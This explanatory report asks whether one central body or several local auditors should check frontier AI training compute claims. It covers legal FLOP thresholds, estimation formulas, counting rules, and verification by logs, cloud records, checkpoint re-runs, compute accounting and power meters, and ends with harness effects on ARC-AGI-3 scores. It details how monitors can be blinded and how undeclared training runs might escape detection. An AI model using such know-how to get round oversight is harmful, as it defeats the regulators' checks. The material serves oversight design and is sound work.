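# Who should audit frontier AI training compute claims: one central body or several local auditors?

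## What is a training compute claim, and what is the choice between auditors?

In a training compute claim, a developer states either how much computation it used to train an AI model or that none of its training runs passed a given threshold. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the model, each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A single chip running at 10^15 operations per second, about the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, would need roughly 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. Developers do this in months by running tens of thousands of chips in parallel.

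Legislators in the European Union and three American states have attached legal duties to training compute totals. Developers do the counting themselves, so the duties depend on someone else being able to check the count. A central auditor is one body that checks every developer's claims using a single method. A local auditor works with one developer, or a few, and learns their systems over repeated engagements. "Local" refers to closeness to the developer, and only sometimes to geography. The question here is which of the two would be more accurate. It is harder to answer than it looks, partly because people mean different things by "accurate" and partly because the choice between central and local usually involves other choices.

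### The thresholds

California's Senate Bill 53 covers "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same definition almost word for word. New York's legislators began with two tests, more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, but then adopted California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, also gives 10^26 as the threshold in all three states. The New York and Illinois laws take effect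 on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Article 51 of the EU's *AI Act* sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 floating-point operations. A model above it is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to belong to the class of models with "systemic risk", unless its provider can show otherwise.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why rules measure training compute when the concern is what models can do. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. They can also estimate it early, because they plan and reserve their chips before a large run begins. The Commission therefore expects an estimate before the run starts, and a notification within two weeks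 of the provider knowing that the model will pass 10^25 operations. In a California Legislature bill analysis, a supporter of Senate Bill 53 argued that a threshold of 10^26 operations exempts all but the companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

Compute does not measure danger. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) described the EU figure as a relic of 2023 that tens of models would soon pass. He reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although the Act allows it to do so.

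The age of a threshold matters to auditors because it affects which runs are close enough to the threshold for a counting error to change the result. A run at ten times the threshold stays above it even if the developer has miscounted by half. As the largest developers' runs move further above a fixed threshold, the runs near it increasingly belong to smaller firms, which are presumably the least able to support an auditor of their own. California's legislators told the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions, and to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

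### Two ways to estimate the total

One standard estimate works from the design of the model. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns from text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). To process one token the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, so four more. That makes six operations for each parameter and each token:

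C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The European Commission works through several small models this way. One with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the smaller model took more compute. Tokens count every time they pass through the model, so a third example, which repeats 61 billion tokens 164 times, has a total of about 10 trillion. The formula suits "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every token. For models that send each token through only part of the network, the full parameter count gives too high a total.

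The other standard estimate works from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

Here N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, U is the utilisation, and L is the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a chip achieves during the run. It is always well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

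An outsider can document the chips, their peak speed and the dates fairly easily. Utilisation is harder to establish, as the Commission's own annex shows. The developers of two of its example models had published chip-hours, but the Commission had to assume a utilisation and chose 50%. One of those models took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, which is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 50% utilisation. At 40% it would be 5.3 × 10^23, though the difference did not matter in that case.

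Near a threshold, a small difference in estimated utilisation can decide whether the law applies. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. At peak speed, the chips would perform 2.33 × 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation the run comes to 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the American threshold of 10^26, and at 45% it comes to 1.05 × 10^26, just over. The run reaches the threshold at about 42.9%. Two competent auditors could therefore agree on the number of chips, the chip model and the dates, and still disagree on whether the law applies because their utilisation estimates differ slightly.

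The two totals in the example differ by 12.5%, which is within the Commission's tolerance. Under its guidelines, a provider may use any method, as long as the estimate is accurate, in the provider's "best judgement", to within 30% of the reported figure. If the developer reported 9.3 × 10^25, any true value from 6.5 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 would fall within that margin, which corresponds to utilisation between 28% and 52%.

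The 30% margin is part of the EU rules, and both estimates put this run at about nine or ten times the EU threshold of 10^25. A fairer comparison is a run a tenth of the size, with 3,000 chips for the same 90 days. Its two estimates fall on either side of 10^25, as the larger run's fall on either side of 10^26, and both would be acceptable under the guidelines. At a 30% margin, any estimate between roughly 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 is compatible with a true total on either side of the EU threshold. The Commission asks providers to report the number to two significant figures, which is more precision than the margin can support. It also asks them to write down their assumptions and uncertainties, which would be far more useful to an auditor. The definitions in the California and Illinois statutes contain neither a margin nor a method.

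An auditor can check one formula against the other. Suppose the invented model is dense and has 500 billion parameters, and the developer's records show 31 trillion training tokens. The design-based formula then gives 9.3 × 10^25, which supports the auditor who said 40%. The check only helps if the 31 trillion tokens are everything that should count.

### What counts towards the total

California and Illinois both count compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the better attempts) or other material modification. If the invented developer's later stages used a little over 7% as much compute as its original run, including them pushes the 40% estimate above 10^26.

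The European Commission's general principle is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a provider trained on synthetic data (text that a model wrote) and has not made that data public, it must count the compute spent on generating the data, including any it discarded. A provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. If it built the model by merging older models, the compute used to train them counts too.

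The Commission's list of what a provider may leave out is longer:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- research that improved the model only through lessons that people learned from it;
- training a "parent" model whose outputs the developer then used to teach this one;
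- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning;
- recalculating intermediate results to save memory.

Some of these exclusions depend on the purpose of the work, but a chip-hour looks much the same whatever its purpose. An experiment counts toward the total if its data or parameters ended up in the final model, but not if it only taught the researchers something. To tell which applies, an auditor has to know what became of the experiment.

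The last item on the list directly affects the invented example. Developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed, because memory is scarcer than arithmetic. A meter on the chip counts the repeated operations, but the Commission's rule excludes them. Engineers may therefore quote utilisation with or without them, and the two figures can easily differ by several percentage points. An auditor who took a figure of 45% from the developer's dashboard without asking which version it was could put the run on the wrong side of the threshold, even if nobody lied.

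The rules also differ. Neither the California nor the Illinois definition mentions synthetic data. If the invented developer had spent a tenth as much compute on unpublished synthetic data as on training, its total would be 1.03 × 10^26 under the Commission's rules but might stay at 9.3 × 10^25 under California's. An auditor in California would have to decide whether to count that compute, and several auditors might well decide differently. This is an argument for having one body settle such points, though it could do so by publishing an interpretation, without carrying out the audits itself.

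### Capability claims

A capability claim is a developer's statement of what a model can or cannot do, usually backed by test results. In the EU, a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP may claim that it still lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the European Commission expects it to submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The standard changes over time, because "high-impact" means matching or exceeding the most advanced models of the day. In the American states, the larger developers must publish how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe.

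Auditing capability claims is different from auditing compute claims. Once a training run is over, its compute has one true value under any given counting rule, even if estimates of it are poor. A test score depends on the harness, which is the software, tools and settings used to test the model. A claim that a model *cannot* do something covers every way of asking it, including ways that no auditor has tried. The Commission concedes that outside evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent, and says that its AI Office will work towards a common approach if necessary. A central method might therefore help more with capability claims than with compute claims if inconsistency is the main problem, but it would help less if the main problem is that evaluators do not know a particular model well enough to bring out what it can do.

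### What an auditor can know

Economists who study banks and other large organisations distinguish hard from soft information, and the distinction applies well to training compute claims. Hard information, such as chip counts, meter readings and token totals, keeps its meaning when someone writes it down and sends it on. Soft information depends on context and judgment and is difficult to pass on. It includes which team's logs are reliable, whether the jobs a company labels "exploratory" really are exploratory, and which engineer will know why a run restarted in the third week.

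In the 30,000-chip example, the number of chips and the dates are hard information. The utilisation figure is also hard in a sense, because it can be sent in an email, but knowing what the engineers left out of it is soft. A central auditor can handle hard information from every developer and compare developers with each other, which a local auditor cannot easily do. A local auditor is more likely to pick up soft information. How much an audit depends on each kind is an empirical question, and the answer may change, because a rule requiring developers to label their jobs in a standard way would turn some soft information into hard information.

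An auditor that works closely with a developer risks capture, meaning that it drifts towards the interests of those it audits. This can happen without bribery. The auditor may hope for another contract or a job, or may have come to see things as the developer's staff do after years of sharing an office. A central body can also be captured, though by the whole industry rather than by one firm, and it has no rival whose stricter findings might reveal the capture.

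### Three choices that travel together

The debate over central or local auditors involves three separate choices: how many auditors there are, how long each one stays with a developer, and who appoints and pays them. People often combine these, using "local" to mean several private firms that have long relationships with the developers who choose and pay them, and "central" to mean one public agency whose inspectors visit and leave.

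The number of auditors, how well they know a developer, and who appoints and pays them can all vary independently. A single national agency could post the same staff inside one developer for five years, which would give it a local auditor's knowledge of that developer. A regulator could keep a roster of ten private firms, assign them by lot, move them every two years and pay them out of a levy on the industry. The developer could also pay the bill while somebody else picks the auditor.

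Illinois law leaves open whether developers use one auditor or several. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay the fee, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The audit provisions in the Illinois General Assembly's text do not limit how many years a developer may keep the same auditor. They also do not prevent every developer from hiring the same firm, which would give Illinois something close to a central auditor chosen by the developers.

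The distinction matters when interpreting evidence. If long-serving inspectors turn out to be lenient, that is a reason to rotate them, but it doesn't help decide between one inspectorate and several. If auditors go easy on clients who pay them, the remedy may be to have someone else pay them, without changing the number of auditors.

### Three meanings of accuracy

Accuracy most plainly means how close the auditor's figure is to the actual total. It can also mean agreement, which is whether two auditors who examine the same run arrive at the same figure. A legal threshold requires only correct classification, meaning that the auditor puts the run on the right side of the threshold.

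These can conflict. Suppose the true total in the invented example is 1.02 × 10^26. An auditor who reports 9.3 × 10^25 is about 9% too low and classifies the run wrongly, while one who reports 1.3 × 10^26 is 27% too high but classifies it correctly. Ten auditors who all assume 40% utilisation will agree on the same wrong total.

Statisticians have a tidy way to express part of this. The average squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias plus its variance:

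mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error a method repeats every time, and variance is the scatter from one estimate to the next. Using a single central method removes the scatter caused by auditors' different habits, but the method's own bias remains and affects the estimates for every developer. A local auditor may reduce the bias for the developer it knows by correcting for that developer's peculiarities, but differences between local auditors add scatter across the industry. Nobody can tell from the formula which effect is larger.

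Agreement between estimates can also mislead when used as evidence. A central auditor scores well on it almost by construction, because one body makes all the estimates. Local auditors look worse as soon as two of them examine the same run and disagree, but if each developer has only one auditor, nobody sees the disagreement. Averaging doesn't help in that case either, because estimates can cancel out some of each other's errors only if they are of the same run.

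Which meaning matters most depends on what the figure is for. A researcher who tracks the growth of training compute wants figures close to the truth. A developer whose rival has a more forgiving auditor will care whether auditors agree. Deciding whether a statute covers a model depends on classifying the run correctly, and the direction of a mistake matters too. Missing a run above the legal threshold exempts a powerful model from duties that legislators meant for it, while the opposite mistake burdens a developer with reports and reviews it did not owe. An auditor who habitually rounded up would make fewer mistakes of the first, more dangerous kind, but its figures would be less close to the truth.

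## How can a compute claim be checked, and which steps need knowledge of the developer?

The methods for checking a compute claim differ mainly in how much they rely on trusting the developer. At one extreme, an outsider compares the developer's published figures with each other. At the other, an inspector reads a power meter that the developer does not control. Methods that require less trust generally cost more, and the evidence for those that require the least comes from simulations and single chips. Some proposed audit schemes accept compute figures on trust at their lower levels of assurance, which is understandable given how immature the alternatives are. A developer trying to hide a training run can weaken all of these methods to some degree.

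### Published figures: DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published unusually full figures for DeepSeek-V3, a language model it released in December 2024. Its technical report gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens and about 2.66 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market and which match the H100's peak speed. The model has 671 billion parameters in all but sends each token through only 37 billion of them. The design-based formula, at six operations per parameter per token, therefore takes the smaller number:

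6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The hardware-based estimate starts from 2.66 million hours, or 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. At a peak of 10^15 operations per second, chips running flat out would have performed 9.6 × 10^24 operations. The actual total is that figure multiplied by the utilisation, which is not among the three published numbers. An auditor can assume a value, or can work out what utilisation would make the two estimates agree:

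(3.3 × 10^24) ÷ (9.6 × 10^24) ≈ 34%

That is an ordinary figure for a large run, so the published numbers are consistent with each other. If the auditor had used 50%, as the European Commission did in its worked examples, the hardware-based total would have been 4.8 × 10^24, which is 46% above the design-based total and outside the Commission's own 30% margin.

The comparison catches large errors well. Mistakenly putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU threshold, but the chips would have had to run at six times their peak speed to reach that total. Smaller errors are easy to miss, because a reader who accepts any utilisation between 25% and 55% would accept any total from 2.4 × 10^24 to 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the same chip-hours.

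The acceptable utilisation also depends on how the engineers set up the run. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit number format, which the H800 handles at about twice its 16-bit speed. The implied utilisation is only 17% when measured against the 8-bit peak. An auditor who did not know which peak to use might find that suspiciously low and look for unreported computation.

Even perfect agreement would not rule out undeclared runs. All the figures come from DeepSeek and describe a single run, excluding the research and experiments that preceded it. A company with 10,000 such chips would have about 88 million GPU-hours available each year, and a run of 2.66 million would use 3% of them. An accurate description of that run would not tell outsiders how the company used the rest.

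### Allocation logs and bills

An auditor with access to records can check chip-hours directly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a "compute provisioning audit", which adds up the computation that a cloud company supplies to each customer. The audit is designed for American export controls, in case the government ever limits how much compute foreign cloud companies may sell to certain customers. The same records would also work for checking compute use against a training threshold.

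In this procedure, the cloud company collects its allocation logs (records of which chips each job held, and when), bills, and any readings of utilisation or power. It applies the hardware-based formula to each customer's jobs, adds up the results, compares the total with the hours it billed, and reports twice a year. If the company cannot measure utilisation, it may use a default value or infer it from power consumption.

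Chip-hours are the dependable part of a compute claim, and they settle many cases without a utilisation figure because no chip can exceed its peak speed. In 16-bit arithmetic, a run needs at least 2.8 million H100-hours to reach 10^25 operations and 28 million to reach 10^26. Anyone with honest records could clear every developer below those limits, from anywhere. DeepSeek-V3's 2.66 million hours fall just short of the lower limit. But if the auditor has to allow for 8-bit arithmetic, that limit halves to 1.4 million hours, and chip-hours alone no longer clear DeepSeek-V3.

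Above the limits, the auditor needs a utilisation figure, and a default value is a poor substitute for a measured one. A central body that applied one default to every developer would always underestimate the compute totals of those whose utilisation is higher than the default.

The audit is cheap compared with methods that need new hardware. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as relatively invasive and of medium effectiveness, and suggest limiting it to customers who use more than a set number of GPU-hours. Its main weakness is that the cloud company carries out every step, from collecting the logs to submitting the report. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their mechanisms rely to some degree on trusting whoever supplies the documents. The problem is worse when a developer owns its data centres, because it keeps the logs itself and no outside company bills it for the compute.

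### Corroboration by cloud providers

A developer that rents its chips leaves a second set of records with the cloud company. Avellar and Grunewald refer readers to *Governing Through the Cloud* for the calculation, in which Heim and colleagues treat cloud companies as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. The cloud company wants payment for every hour it supplies, and the developer doesn't want to pay for hours it didn't receive, so a figure both accept is probably close to the truth. This argument is somewhat weaker when the cloud company has also invested in the developer, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Amazon has in Anthropic.

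Agreement between the two sets of books confirms how many chips the developer held and for how long, but not which jobs contributed to the final model. The Commission's counting rules include compute used to generate unpublished training data but exclude compute used to answer customers' questions. A cloud company may find these hard to tell apart, because in both cases a finished model is producing text, so somebody has to ask the developer what the output was for.

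A developer can also spread its work over several cloud companies. Avellar and Grunewald think the audits would probably need a platform on which providers share information, much as banks share signs of fraud. That favours a central body, which could receive every provider's report and add up each customer's compute. A local auditor assigned to one developer could do the same, but only for the providers the developer told it about.

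### Saved checkpoints and partial re-runs

Developers routinely save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes using checkpoints to enforce rules on large training runs. Shavit adapted the idea from "proof-of-learning", a method for showing that someone trained a model in the way they claim.

His scheme has several steps:

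1. At random moments, firmware on each chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that would change if the weights were different.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, consisting of the training data, the settings and the intermediate checkpoints.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, reads their fingerprints and asks the developer for the matching transcripts.
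4. The inspector and the developer check that training in the way the transcript describes would have produced those weights.

The last step works because training is nearly deterministic. Training on the same data in the same order with the same settings produces almost the same weights, so it should be very hard to construct a false transcript that also produces them.

Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so later designs have the verifier repeat only parts of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes such a procedure for fine-tuning. The verifier loads the saved state at the start of a block of training steps, confirms that its hash matches the record, recomputes the steps and compares the results with the recorded ones. The block passes if the differences stay within a numerical tolerance, which is needed because even a faithful re-run will not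 match the original exactly.

A verified transcript is especially useful for checking a compute claim because the auditor doesn't need to know the chips' utilisation. The transcript establishes the model's size and the number of tokens, from which the auditor can calculate the total. This total counts an operation only once if the chips repeated it to save memory, as the Commission's rule requires.

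Re-running even 1% of a training run of 10^26 operations would take 10^24 operations, or about a month on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. The developer would also have to let the verifier use its data and weights, which Shavit expects developers to refuse unless the verifier can do the check without seeing them.

Choosing which chips to inspect is much cheaper than it might seem. If a share q of a developer's chips hold a fingerprint from a large run, an inspector who draws n chips at random will find at least one with probability

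1 − (1 − q)^n

Shavit considers the case of a developer with 100,000 H100s. A training run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations spread over a year would occupy about 4% of the chips, and 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of finding it. A run of just under 10^25 operations would occupy about 0.3%, and the same chance of finding it would require 771 inspections a year. He estimates that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10^25 operations across ten million chips worldwide, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Ten million was more than five times the world's stock of such chips in 2022, but the stock has grown quickly since.

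Random inspection suits a distant body because it requires a complete list of chips and a source of random numbers, but no familiarity with the developer's staff. Interpreting the results is harder because different training programs store the weights in different regions of memory, and Shavit found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a model or doing unrelated scientific work such as climate modelling. He therefore expected developers would have to exempt some chips from the scheme at first.

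The scheme also depends on hardware features that many existing chips lack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews another proposal, FlexHEG. A separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure would keep verifiable records of training and count operations directly, without double-counting. If engineers could make such a device trustworthy, it would resolve most of the argument about utilisation.

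### Compute accounting

A verified transcript shows that a declared run happened as the developer described it. It does not show that the developer declared everything. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate these problems clearly. Their working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been through formal peer review, divides verification into four goals:

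- confirm that declared uses of compute were as the developer described them;
- confirm that the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require;
- confirm that known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- confirm that there are no unknown data centres capable of it.

Compute accounting addresses the third goal. The auditor works out how much computation the developer's chips could have done over a period, subtracts everything the developer declared, and checks whether the remainder is big enough to contain a run that the rules cover.

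Suppose the invented developer from the earlier example, which trained a model on 30,000 chips for 90 days, owns 100,000 chips. That gives it 216 million chip-hours over the 90 days, of which the declared run used 65 million. The developer has to account for the rest as experiments, serving customers, repairs and idle time. At 40% utilisation, a second run of 10^26 operations would need 69 million chip-hours, or 32% of the total, so the auditor could leave nearly a third of the hours unexplained and still rule out such a run. A run of 10^25 operations would need only 3.2%, so ruling it out would require the auditor to explain about 97% of the chip-hours.

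These tolerances shrink as developers grow. With a million chips, the 32% tolerance falls to 3.2% and the 3.2% tolerance falls to 0.32%. At that scale, routine crashed jobs, chips awaiting repair and unlabelled experiments could easily take up more chip time than the run the auditor is looking for.

The chip count is the easier half of the calculation to check. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections, in which inspectors compare serial numbers with inventory records, as highly effective but labour-intensive. They also note that American export rules do not generally require companies to keep inventory logs. However, data-centre operators with "validated end user" status must keep them and report twice a year. Extending that duty to other companies would give a central body a reliable chip total to start from.

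Knowing the developer matters most when judging the hours that remain unexplained. A distant accountant who finds 4% of the hours unexplained can't tell whether that is normal for the cluster. Someone who has followed the cluster for a year would know that it usually loses 4% to restarts, and would notice if the figure rose to 7%. This familiarity would be less necessary if auditors could better predict, from a workload and a description of the cluster, the best utilisation it could achieve and the power it should draw. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

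Researchers have proposed devices that would collect better evidence for the accounts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method for fingerprinting all the data entering and leaving a cluster. This provides raw evidence of compute use, but others must still judge whether the declared work was correct and permitted. The method does not address hardware the developer never declared.

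Baker and colleagues think that devices on or beside the chips need substantial research before anyone could rely on them. Three of the six verification layers they describe depend on people instead: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The first two are relatively simple and have precedents, but nobody knows how effective they would be. Interviews most obviously need soft information, because the interviewer has to know the organisation well enough to recognise an answer that does not fit.

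### Power and current meters

A meter on the electricity supply requires the least trust, because the developer controls neither the meter nor its readings. Researchers have used such meters to find out whether a facility is training a model and, separately, how much computation it has done.

Results on detecting training from a facility's power draw are encouraging, but they come from simulations. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, so the facility's power draw rises and falls in a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations of a facility that had declared only inference, or running finished models for users, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised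 training runs from five minutes of power data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

A basic meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each one over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real multi-chip facility. They took their model of training power from published work and built their own model of inference power, without checking it against measured data. The 96% therefore describes how well the program separates simulated training from simulated inference, and the rate in a real data centre might be quite different. The alarm also responds to any regular rhythm in power use, and bulk inference or a chip's own power controls can produce one similar to training. Kimpson and colleagues recommend setting the alarm threshold from each facility's own records of periods without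 training, and keeping a list of its harmless rhythms. A central auditor would therefore need someone to learn how each facility normally uses power before it could rely on the readings.

Measuring the amount of computation is harder. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, measured the energy used per operation on an Nvidia A100, an older chip. It ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on the number format. Even within one 16-bit format, it varied by a factor of two depending on the data. The same amount of electricity can therefore correspond to very different amounts of computation.

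They express the resulting uncertainty as the most undeclared computation that a reading cannot exclude, as a share of what the chip could do in the declared format at full speed. The share can exceed one because chips run some other formats faster. It falls as the auditor learns more about the work:

| What the auditor knows besides the power reading | Undeclared computation it cannot exclude |
|---|---|
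| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock setting | 0.34 |
| Also that any undeclared work resembles two model components the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 |

All of these are upper limits, and in the first case Kimpson and colleagues showed by experiment that the true value is at least 0.41. Re-running the work lowers the limit a great deal if the auditor knows the chip's clock speed. Otherwise the limit stays near 1, and no method of observing the clock from outside is ready for use. The 0.34 also assumes that the auditor's chips use nearly the same energy per operation as the developer's. The researchers found differences of 2–3% between A100s of the same model and did not measure the gap between different models.

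The developer with 100,000 chips in the earlier example could perform 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at peak speed. If the single-chip figures carried over, a limit of 0.34 would allow up to 2.6 × 10^26 undeclared operations, more than twice the American threshold. A limit of 0.059 would allow up to 4.6 × 10^25, which rules out an undeclared run of 10^26 operations but not one of 10^25. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that the figures carry over, and they do not provide a calculation for a whole facility.

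These numbers are still the best available measure of what workload knowledge adds to an audit, and by that measure it seems to add a lot. Much of that knowledge can be used remotely. A central body with the developer's code and data could re-run the work on its own chips without visiting. The limit falls by a factor of almost five if the auditor assumes that undeclared work would resemble certain model components, but that assumption is a judgment about what the developer might plausibly be doing.

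A third study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026), shows what happens when an auditor's knowledge of the workloads is wrong. It used 23 hours of recordings from a probe clamped to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200. Kimpson taught a monitor to recognise the declared work, which was inference and idling, and to raise an alarm at anything else. The monitor needed no examples of training. With a complete set of reference recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained undeclared training. On the test day it detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

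Kimpson then introduced different errors into the reference set. When he left idling out altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, which made it useless but was an obvious failure. It was worse when he left idling out of the recordings that defined normal activity but kept it in those that set the alarm threshold. The unfamiliar signal raised the threshold, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes without raising any alarms on declared work. Recordings that contained some training could cause the same unnoticed failure.

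An auditor reading that monitor from a central office would have seen no alerts and wrongly concluded that no training was happening. Kimpson proposes running some known training from time to time to confirm that the monitor reacts. In his recordings, the working monitor flagged all of the known training and the blinded one flagged 0.17%. This test can still miss subtler errors, so he also wants verifiers to witness the reference recordings themselves. Knowledge of the developer helps here only if the auditor acquires it independently. An auditor who knows the developer very well but accepts its list of normal workloads without watching the recordings may still build a monitor that detects nothing.

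The experiment used one chip and one small model. A large developer runs hundreds of different workloads and changes them constantly, and Kimpson did not test how much more effort it would take to keep the reference set complete at that scale. An alarm from his monitor also shows only that a workload was undeclared, so someone still has to find out what it was.

### Sorting the steps

Each method contains some work that a distant central body can do from hard information and some that requires familiarity with the developer's workloads.

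| Method | From a distance, with hard information | With familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures | Compute both totals and the implied utilisation | Judge whether that utilisation is normal for the run |
| Logs and bills | Clear developers with too few chip-hours to reach the threshold | Decide which jobs contributed to the model |
| Cloud records | Add up one customer's hours across providers | Find out what the customer's inference was for |
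| Checkpoints | Draw chips at random, compare hashes, re-run segments | Locate the weights in memory and choose a sensible tolerance |
| Compute accounting | Count chips and subtract the declared hours | Explain the remainder |
| Meters | Collect readings and watch for alarms | Build the reference set and investigate alarms |

The central body's work comes first in nearly every row, and it may be enough for a developer far below a threshold. Familiarity with the developer matters for runs near a threshold and for searching a large fleet for undeclared runs.

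How much familiarity an auditor needs is less clear. A reference that Kimpson built from a few minutes of one session flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days as abnormal, while one built from recordings spread over several days worked well. This suggests that a single visit isn't enough, but it doesn't show that an auditor has to stay for years. A central body could send its own staff to a developer for a few weeks to collect recordings and bring them back, though the staff would have to return whenever the workloads changed.

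Regulators could also move some entries from the right-hand column to the left, for instance by requiring developers to record each run's number format and the cause of every restart. A central body would still need someone close enough to the work to know whether the records were true.

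## Why do auditors of the same model reach different capability results?

Two competent auditors can report very different capability scores for the same model without either making an error. Unlike a compute total, a capability score has no single true value, because it depends on the harness that ran the model, the rules for marking its answers, and the effort testers put into drawing out its best performance. Evaluators call this effort elicitation, and it includes how long they let the model reason, how many attempts they allow, and how well they fit the tools to the model. Auditors can make different choices on all of these.

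### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games built by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs AI benchmarks. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

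ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results in which Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same semi-private set of games.

The harnesses differ in what information the model carries forward. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations. For Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the earlier part of a conversation when it grows too long, a process called compaction.

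Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and enabling compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI has reason to prefer the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra suggest the same effect.

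ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures are each harness's best result, so they come from different rows. At maximum effort, the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. Effort affects scores a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, so an auditor can't correct for harness and effort separately. In the Standard harness, Astra even did better with no reasoning than with a little. Higher spending doesn't explain the Provider Adapter's better results, because its runs cost less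 at every effort level.

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness measures how models compare under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. An auditor checking a claim that a model lacks some capability should give more weight to the Provider Adapter result, because OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in its own products. Anyone relying on the Standard result alone would have underestimated what customers could do with Astra.

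### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

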